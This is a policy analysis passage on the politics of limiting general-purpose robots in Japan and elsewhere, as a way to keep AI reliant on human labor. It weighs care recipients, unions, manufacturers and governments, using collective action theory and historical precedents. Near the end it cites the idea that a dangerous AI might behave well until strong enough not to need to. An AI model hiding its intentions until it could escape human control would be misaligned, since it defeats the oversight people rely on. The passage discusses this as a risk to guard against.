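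Neither union was trying to keep AI dependent on people. A union that wins a job guarantee may stop objecting to the robots, and one that wins a ban at home may not care how many robots are used abroad. Unions could be useful allies for supporters of restraint, but they might leave as soon as an employer made a good offer.

Care workers have much less bargaining power. A strike at a nursing home would first hurt the residents, many of whom could not go a morning without help. Japan's more than 2 million care workers are spread across many small employers, and only a small minority belong to a union. Fixed fees also limit what a home could concede. If slowing robots made care jobs harder or scarcer, these workers would probably leave for other jobs rather than organize for robots.

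Packers and cleaners who fear robots may also have little influence if they have no strong union. In American presidential elections between 2000 and 2016, one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered local turnout by an estimated 0.64 percentage points. Competition from Chinese imports had no such effect. In Britain, research cited by Magistro and colleagues found that people who gained from new technology became more likely to vote and to support the government. If both patterns hold for general-purpose robots, their spread would gradually shift political influence from voters who want to slow robots to those who don't.

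### Robot makers, employers and governments

The organized supporters of robots have more money and clearer goals than any of the groups that would lose care. Hyundai wants both to sell humanoids and to use them, so restraint would hurt it in two ways. Smaller employers that can't fill jobs have a similar interest. *'No one's raising their hand'* (Gioino, 2026) cites a 2024 survey which found that labor shortages were the main reason Japanese companies were turning to automation and AI.

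Japan's government also favors robots. Its economy ministry hopes that by 2040 Japanese companies will hold 30 percent of the world market for physical AI, meaning AI that controls machines. Gioino also reports a $6.3 billion investment in robotics under Prime Minister Takaichi. Udinmwen's *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (2026) describes a further target of 10 million robots, or about one for every 11 people in Japan by then.

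To reach 10 million in 14 years, Japan would have to add about 710,000 robots a year. Epoch AI thinks the whole world could now make fewer humanoids than that in a year, though many of the 10 million may be simpler machines. Governments often miss such targets, but once a ministry has published one, officials have a reason to oppose any treaty that would make it impossible to meet, and companies can quote it back to them.

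The ministry plans to use robots in warehouses, factories and data centers, as Gioino describes it. Japan also wants them for home care, but frail people are not the main reason for this support. A government that exempted care robots from restraint would therefore still face most of the industry's opposition. But manufacturers that want to sell robots to warehouses would lose their most sympathetic argument, that restraint would keep help from someone like an 88-year-old woman who is waiting for it.

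The industry might not stay united. A permit system could suit a large manufacturer that already held permits, because it would keep out new competitors. Makers of bed sensors and patient lifts could gain customers if general-purpose robots became scarce.

The table compares the groups and gives each one's share of the vote in Japan. The shares are rough, and they overlap because many caregivers are also contributors. They are based on assumed turnout of 25 percent among care users, 60 percent among family caregivers and 55 percent among care workers.

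| Group | Stake in restraint | Share of votes, 2024 | Organization | What they would probably ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail older people | Could lose the most, and have little time to wait | under 3% | Very weak, mostly through relatives and care homes | More help of any kind |
| Other people aged 60 and over | Mixed, since many will need care later | about 45% | Strong, because every large party wants their votes | Protected pensions and care |
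| Family caregivers | Lose time and sometimes earnings | about 7% | Moderate, with a changing membership | Paid leave, cash and pension credits |
| Contributors under 60 | Small visible cost, possibly a large hidden one | 52% | Moderate, helped by employers and some parties | Lower taxes and premiums |
| Care workers | Mixed | about 2% | Weak | Higher pay |
| Workers whom robots could replace | Gain pay and job security | uncertain, but more than care workers | Strong in ports and car factories, often weak elsewhere | Job guarantees |
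| Robot makers and large employers | Lose sales and cheap labor | very few | Very strong, with government backing | No limits, or exemptions for themselves |

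## Do concentrated costs and diffuse safety benefits doom restraint?

A few companies would each lose a lot from restraint, while billions of people would each gain a little safety. Policies like that are hard to pass, but democracies have held back valuable technologies before, sometimes for decades. Restraint would probably be most at risk some years after it began, when people in care could see robots working well in another country but couldn't get one themselves.

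### Why a few large losers can beat many small winners

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) explained why people who share an interest often fail to act on it. If a campaign succeeds, even group members who did nothing benefit. In a large group, one person's effort also makes no noticeable difference, so a self-interested member leaves the work to others. Small groups have less of this problem because each member's share of the benefit may be large enough to justify some effort.

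Suppose a limit on robots would cost five manufacturers $1 billion each and give 100 million people extra safety worth $100 each. The public would gain $10 billion and the manufacturers would lose $5 billion. Suppose also that a $1 million campaign has a 1 percent chance of deciding whether the limit is adopted. That chance is worth $10 million to each manufacturer and $1 to each member of the public, so only a manufacturer would pay for a campaign.

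Large groups can organize if they can make people join or offer members something extra. Olson thought most unions could not survive without some form of compulsory membership. Groups that can do neither "suffer in silence", he wrote, and his examples include taxpayers, consumers and migrant farm workers. The people restraint might save have no association, but neither do most of the people who would go without care because of it.

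Voting is an exception, because it takes so little effort that many people do it without asking whether their vote will matter. Olson quotes Samuel Johnson's remark that the English of the 18th century would not pay twenty shillings to bring back their exiled royal family, but would vote for it by twenty to one. Restraint could also do better at the polls than in lobbying, if a party ever made it a major issue.

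Olson allows another exception in a footnote about utopian movements. If a benefit is enormous, even a tiny increase in its probability can be worth one person's effort. Preventing human extinction is a benefit of that size, though mainly for people who care about strangers. Suppose a $1,000 donation lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion, and a life is worth $10 million. The donation buys a thousandth of a cent's worth of safety for the donor, but about $80,000 worth for all 8 billion people combined. A few altruists, or one rich foundation, could therefore pay for a campaign that benefits everyone.

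Olson's theory also seems to predict less regulation of other kinds than governments adopt. In 1970, the US Congress passed strict limits on car exhaust against the wishes of the carmakers. Melnick, a political scientist, explains that the theory implies lawmakers would neglect people who want clean air, because each gains only a little while the costs fall on a few companies. Diffuse benefits make regulation harder to pass, but politicians sometimes act for an unorganized public because they expect voters to reward them.

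### Which losers count?

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits are each concentrated on a few people or spread over many. The table uses his names for the four resulting kinds of politics. The examples come from *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter by Cameron, a political scientist at Princeton.

| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
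|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest group politics: hospitals against insurers | Entrepreneurial politics: gun control |
| **Diffuse costs** | Client politics: tax loopholes | Majoritarian politics: defense against asteroids |

Restraint looks like entrepreneurial politics if robot makers are the main losers. The name refers to the political entrepreneur, someone willing to spend years organizing people who would each gain only a little. Without such a person, the organized opponents usually win.

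Restraint moves to a different cell if one counts different people.

| Main losers | Main winners | Kind of politics |
|---|---|---|
| Robot makers and large employers | Everyone, through safety | Entrepreneurial |
| Contributors, through slower growth | Everyone, through safety | Majoritarian |
| Robot makers and large employers | Dockworkers, car workers and packers | Interest group |
| Contributors, through higher prices | Dockworkers, car workers and packers | Client |

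The cost to frail older people is concentrated, in that each could lose a lot, but they can't lobby like a company. Cameron replaces Wilson's distinction with a simpler test, whether each side has an effective organization, partly because politics itself shapes who bears a cost. By that test, frail people resemble what Cameron calls the future victims of gun violence, who can't organize because they don't yet know who they are. Similarly, a 70-year-old who will need help washing in six years doesn't know that yet.

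Who bears the costs can also change over time. Today only manufacturers and their investors would lose something they already have. If 100,000 care homes and families owned robots, a law that stopped them from buying replacements would meet resistance in many towns. Supporters of restraint therefore have a political reason to act early, in addition to the technical reasons given at the start of this report.

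### Who gets the safety?

Suppose restraint lowers by one percentage point the chance that a catastrophe kills everyone very soon. A frail person with 5 years left would gain 0.05 expected years of life (1 percent of 5), while a 25-year-old with 60 years left would gain 0.6.

Restraint also leaves the frail person with less help. Suppose going without a robot for a year is as bad as losing 0.03 years of life, or 11 days. Over five years, the loss is 0.15 years, three times what the person gains in safety.

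| | Frail person, 5 years left | 60-year-old, 25 years left | 25-year-old, 60 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain if the danger is immediate | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Gain if the danger is three years away | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Loss from five years without robot help | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Net result, immediate danger | −0.10 | +0.25 | +0.60 |
| Net result, danger three years away | −0.13 | +0.22 | +0.57 |

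The frail person breaks even only if restraint lowers the risk by three percentage points, or by more if the danger is not immediate. The table leaves out money and assumes the other two people need no care during the delay.

The result is very different for the country as a whole. About 6 million people in Japan use care insurance and 117 million don't. If those 117 million have 35 years left on average, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth about 41 million years of life. The frail lose 0.9 million years' worth of help. Restraint would make up for that loss if it lowered the risk by 0.02 percentage points, or about 1 in 4,600. But nobody knows whether a limit on robots would achieve even this, and the calculation leaves out the losses of contributors and family caregivers. A large total gain also does little for people who bear the losses without sharing in it.

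### Should older people want AI to hurry?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a much stronger claim about age. Bostrom, a philosopher long known for warning about AI, asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence if only people alive today count. Without it, they have about 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, with a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now beats never launching when

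(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent.

But the choice is usually between launching now and launching later, and Bostrom's more detailed models allow for safety research during the wait. In many of them, the best option is to reach very capable AI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it fully. Old and sick people should want an earlier launch than others, because they may die waiting. Giving extra weight to the worst off, many of whom are old or ill, also favors an earlier launch.

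Whether a delay helps someone depends heavily on their age. On the assumptions used earlier, about two thirds of the people now in care would have left it, mostly by dying, before a five-year delay ended. If we ignore the value of the years in between, such a delay helps a frail person only if it roughly triples the chance that the launch goes well, for example from 30 to 90 percent. A healthy 25-year-old has more than a 99 percent chance of surviving the delay, so raising the chance of a good launch from 90 to 90.4 percent would be enough.

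In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström objects to both Bostrom's calculation and its possible effect on people in power. He points out that the calculation leaves out everyone not yet born and uses an estimate of people's welfare instead of what they want. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. He also notes that Bostrom never mentions consent, although a launch would endanger everyone. Häggström thinks a launch should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

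Häggström's point about preferences matters more for predicting politics, because people vote for what they want, even if a model implies they should want something else. Bostrom accepts that stated preferences may differ from narrow self-interest, and leaves future generations for later work. The argument about consent is harder to apply to robots, because a woman in a care home has agreed neither to the risk from AI nor to going without a robot.

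Bostrom's argument also applies only partly to restraint as this report defines it. A limit on robots need not stop AI from designing drugs, though it could slow the laboratories and factories that would test and make the drugs. An agreement like Plan A would also delay superintelligence, so an old person who shares Bostrom's hopes could lose far more than five years of robot help.

The invented figure of 0.03 can be checked against a study that Bostrom cites. Researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two thirds would give up at most a month, or 0.08 years. A robot that helps someone wash doesn't restore their health, so its help should be worth less than 0.08 years to most of these patients, and 0.03 may be too high. The people who would have decided on the patients' behalf underestimated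 how reluctant the patients were to give up time, and a daughter who campaigns for her father may make the same mistake.

### What grandparents might accept for their grandchildren

An old woman may accept a personal loss to protect her grandchildren. Bostrom replies that young people also care about their parents and grandparents, so the two concerns might roughly cancel out.

In the robot example, relatives' concern for each other doesn't cancel out, because their stakes are unequal. With restraint, the frail woman loses 0.10 years overall, while her 25-year-old grandson gains 0.6. She would favor restraint if she valued a year of his life at more than a sixth of a year of her own. He would still favor it even if he valued her time as highly as his.

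Delaying superintelligence might take away the old woman's only chance of living for centuries. That makes the two stakes closer in size, so Bostrom's reply is more convincing. An appeal to grandchildren is therefore a better argument for slowing robots than for delaying medical breakthroughs. It does little to persuade someone with no younger relatives, unless they care about strangers or people not yet born.

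### Safety for every country, lost exports for a few

One country's restraint would protect people everywhere. Japan has about 1.5 percent of the world's population, so if everyone benefits equally, about 98.5 percent of the benefit of Japanese restraint would go to people abroad, while Japanese voters would bear most of the cost. In an appendix added in 1971, Olson notes that governments tend to provide too little of anything that also benefits foreigners, because they have reason to ignore those benefits.

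Countries that make robots would lose the most. Italy would mainly lose the help of robots it might have imported, while China, Japan, South Korea and the United States would also lose sales and jobs. A robot-making country that slowed robots on its own might lose its customers to a rival, leaving the world hardly any safer.

A ton of carbon dioxide that Italy doesn't emit helps the climate whatever China does. Slowing robots is different, because if China built enough of them to run a chip industry without people, Italian restraint would no longer keep AI dependent on human labor. But a government that cheated would also endanger its own citizens. If it believed in the danger, it might prefer restraint as long as it trusted other governments to hold back too. That fits the finding that older Americans are more cautious about AI when a question doesn't mention China.

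Only a few countries make robots or advanced chips in large numbers, which is an advantage because small groups find it easier to act together. These countries may still share the burden unevenly. Olson and the economist Richard Zeckhauser found that larger members of military alliances tend to pay a disproportionate share of the costs, while smaller ones benefit from their effort. The United States and China would probably have to bear most of the burden of any agreement on robots.

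Bostrom says an agreement could fail if governments cheat in secret, quarrel over accusations of cheating, or exempt the military, which would move AI work to where the public can see least of it. Robots are probably harder to hide than software, because they need factories and suppliers, but inspectors would still struggle to tell a warehouse robot from one intended for a weapons plant.

### Could restraint survive because nobody notices the loss?

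Restraint mostly deprives people of benefits they have not yet had, and people rarely campaign for a machine they have never seen. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, suggest another reason restraint might last. A majority can reject a change that would benefit most people, simply because they don't know in advance who will gain.

Their example works as follows for 100 voters. Forty of them know that a reform will benefit them. Of the other 60, 20 will gain and 40 will lose, but none of the 60 knows which group they will be in. Each gain and each loss is worth 0.2. With full information, 60 people would vote for the reform. Without it, each of the 60 uncertain voters expects

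(20 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.2) / 60 ≈ −0.067

so all 60 vote against, and the reform fails by 60 to 40. Nobody has made a mistake or been unusually cautious.

Uncertainty can also help a bad reform pass, if a few people might win a lot and most would lose a little. But once it is in force, people find out how they have fared and can repeal it. When a reform is rejected, people don't find out how they would have fared, so it stays rejected. Fernandez and Rodrik had trade policy in mind. In South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey, businesses opposed opening the economy to trade, authoritarian governments did it anyway, and many of the same businesses later defended the policy.

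If a country already limits robots, the limit could survive even if a majority would benefit from lifting it. Care home owners and robot engineers know that they would gain. Some warehouse workers would get better jobs maintaining robots and others would lose their jobs, but they can't tell which group they would be in, so they may vote to keep the limit.

This advantage begins only after restraint becomes law. Until then, robots are legal and restricting them requires votes. Cameron describes how an American bill can fail in committee, in either chamber, on the president's desk or in court, and most do. The same obstacles would later make a law restricting robots hard to repeal.

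The argument also assumes that voters don't learn what they are missing while the limit is in force, which would be true only if every country had one. If South Korea allowed care robots and Japan did not, Japanese families would see videos of robots helping Korean grandmothers get up at night without a wait, and they would know who was keeping that help from them.

*Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment in the same journal as the original article, uses the same trade model to argue that uncertainty may also help reforms survive. People move into work that a reform rewards, then vote to keep the reform even if they would once have opposed it. A country that let robots spread for ten years would have many people whose work depended on them, and it could find restraint almost impossible to introduce.

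### Free-riding abroad or conflict at home?

Research on climate change suggests a third view, that restraint depends mostly on who wins a fight inside each country. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2018) argues that conflict between domestic winners and losers, such as makers of wind turbines and coal companies, explains climate policy better than free-riding does. Free-riding, in which each country wants the others to cut emissions, is the usual explanation, but the paper's review of data, archives and interviews found weak support for it.

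Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, set out the two predictions at the center of the dispute. If free-riding were the main problem, a country would match its efforts to those of others and do little without a formal agreement. Aklin and Mildenberger argue that governments have not behaved this way.

Action by one country doesn't rule out free-riding, though. In Olson's theory, a member of a small group may act alone if its own share of the benefit is large enough, but it will do less than would be best for the group. Both problems can also hold a government back at the same time.

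Domestic politics probably best explains whether a country would restrain robots at all. A government that relied on unions and on voters worried about AI might pass a limit without waiting for a treaty, while one that relied on manufacturers might refuse even if every rival country agreed to a limit. Other countries would matter more for how long the limit lasted, because voters would see the benefits of robots abroad and the country would lose export markets to foreign robots.

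### What happened with drugs, crops and reactors

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that societies have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power and genetically modified food. A less familiar example is vaccines against strep A bacteria. American regulators barred human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Most of those people could not have known that an American rule had anything to do with their illness, so the loss was largely invisible. The list is weak evidence of how often attempts to slow a technology succeed, because it leaves out the ones that failed.

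**AIDS drugs.** In October 1988, about 1,500 protesters from the campaign group ACT UP disrupted the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs are safe and effective enough to sell. They said its delays were killing people with AIDS. According to *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, written by a participant and published in The Nation, activists pushed for accelerated approval and a "parallel track" that offered patients new drugs free before approval. They got both, helped by an existing trend toward faster approval. The FDA had already cut its average approval time from 7.8 to 4.2 years, the Los Angeles Times reported in 1989.

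Like frail older people, many of these patients would die before a slow process ended. But many were young adults with friends who could join a protest, and they had a diagnosis and knew the names of the drugs they wanted. Manufacturers also stood to gain from faster approval. An 88-year-old who can't stand up alone has few of these advantages, and there is no robot yet that she could demand by name. As this case shows, people whose losses were invisible can quickly become a political force once they can identify themselves and the product they are waiting for.

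Some activists later changed their minds. Treatment Action Group's *Access Versus Answers* describes how patients got expensive and toxic drugs without data showing that the drugs saved lives. Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty* quotes one campaigner as saying "We were naive," and reports that some activists had come to want more thorough testing even if it delayed new treatments. People with little time left can still value caution when they are the ones in danger. General-purpose robots would mostly endanger everyone else, so frail people might have less reason to change their minds.

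The European Union's restrictions on genetically modified crops are strong evidence that concentrated costs don't always doom a policy. The EU stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1998, resumed in 2004, and since 2015 has let member countries ban their cultivation. Large seed companies, many of them American, lost a market. The United States won a trade case over the delays, but farmers in the EU have still grown almost no genetically modified crops except one type of maize, mainly in Spain.

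When Europe restricted genetically modified crops, the public gave up benefits it could not see, as it would if it slowed robots. But shoppers had plenty of other food and little reason to want the new crops, and many of the companies that lost were foreign. Europe also kept importing modified soy for animal feed, which met the needs of livestock farmers, who could have become powerful opponents. An aging country has no equally good substitute for a missing care worker. Europeans were also worried about what they themselves would eat, whereas the argument for restraint depends on people worrying about what AI might do if it no longer needed humans for physical work.

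Germany decided around 2000 to phase out nuclear power, but in 2010 a different government extended the life of the reactors. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. Within months Germany had permanently shut eight of its 17 reactors and scheduled the rest to close by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, only a few months late, even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made energy scarce.

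Domestic conflict explains these reversals better than free-riding does. Germany decided to phase out nuclear power while France kept its reactors, and policy changed with the governing parties and public opinion. Germany's anti-nuclear movement had been organizing since the 1970s and already had a party in parliament when the accident happened. The costs were concentrated on four power companies, and the government later agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion in compensation.

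Germany gave up nuclear reactors it already had, which should have been harder than forgoing machines that had not been built. But much of the safety benefit stayed in the country, because a German reactor accident would have hurt Germans most. Coal, gas, wind and imports could also replace the electricity, though this cost money and caused pollution. If an aging country restrained robots, most of the safety benefit would go to people abroad, and daughters would often have to do the care work that robots would have done.

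Restraint has lasted in Europe and Germany where voters feared a danger close to home and could do without the product. A society short of care workers could not do without robots, and its voters would not fear such a danger unless they came to see AI as a threat to their own families.

### What could change the politics

Compensation can weaken opposition, as it did with the German power companies. Frail people would have to receive it during the delay. Japan's health system uses a benchmark of ¥5 million per year of healthy life to judge whether a drug is worth its price. At that rate, compensating for the hypothetical loss of 0.03 years would take ¥150,000 a year for each frail person, or ¥900 billion a year for 6 million people. If Japan split this the way it splits its other care costs, an employee earning ¥340,000 a month would pay about ¥180 a month more. Most contributors would accept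 that or not notice. But money alone would not produce more care workers.

**Time limits** would make restraint easier to pass. A voter who doubts the danger may accept three years but not an open-ended ban, though Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium can become permanent. An expiring law also reverses the status quo advantage that Fernandez and Rodrik describe, because supporters have to win a new vote to keep it, possibly after robots have proved useful abroad. If a temporary restriction came too early and nothing happened, people might conclude that it had been pointless and refuse another when the danger was real. A law could tie its end to a test instead of a date, such as whether AI could keep the power grid and chip factories running without people, but the two sides would then argue about the test.

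**A visible accident** could change opinion quickly, as Fukushima did in Germany. Cameron advises people with an unpopular cause to have a detailed plan ready, because public attention soon fades and opponents will call for more study until it does. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that anyone should count on such an accident. A small one may look like a fault that engineers can fix, a very large one may come too late, and a dangerous AI might behave well until it was strong enough not to need to. They also suggest that it is wrong to let people come to harm to win support. The type of accident also matters. If a care robot dropped a resident, the likely response would be better safety standards for lifting, which would not keep AI dependent on people.

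Sterri and Skjelbred prefer **an alliance with unions**. They want a long-lasting international ban on developing advanced AI, and think workers who lose their jobs to it could provide the political force. Unions have members in many countries and don't need to believe in an AI takeover to want a ban. Small businesses that AI threatens might join them. In Wilson's terms, such an alliance would add a concentrated benefit to a diffuse one and turn entrepreneurial politics into interest group politics, where both sides are organized.

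However, they think workers will mobilize only if job losses are fast and widespread, which a limit on robots would make less likely. They even consider letting automation speed up to provoke a reaction. They also expect a ban on using AI to have weak support and to let research continue, so that much more capable systems would enter the market all at once when it ended. Robots are a partial exception, because manufacturers would still need years to build factories and suppliers after a ban ended. Deliberately hurting workers to recruit them could also destroy the alliance if the workers found out. Supporters of restraint would do better to offer unions something they already want, such as a say over new machines at work, though the Hyundai dispute suggests that many members would settle for money.

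Exempting care robots from the slowdown would be the most direct way to split the opposition. Cameron calls this tweaking the objective, meaning that supporters give up part of what they want so that one group of opponents no longer has a reason to fight. Europe did something similar when it let livestock farmers import genetically modified feed. If Japan licensed one general-purpose robot for each of its 6 million care users, frail people and their families would lose much less, and the total would still be far below the ceiling of 80 million that Plan A sets for the United States. But these robots could also work in factories, so the government would have to control where they worked and who could update their software. Companies with warehouses would also have a reason to pass off their robots as care robots.
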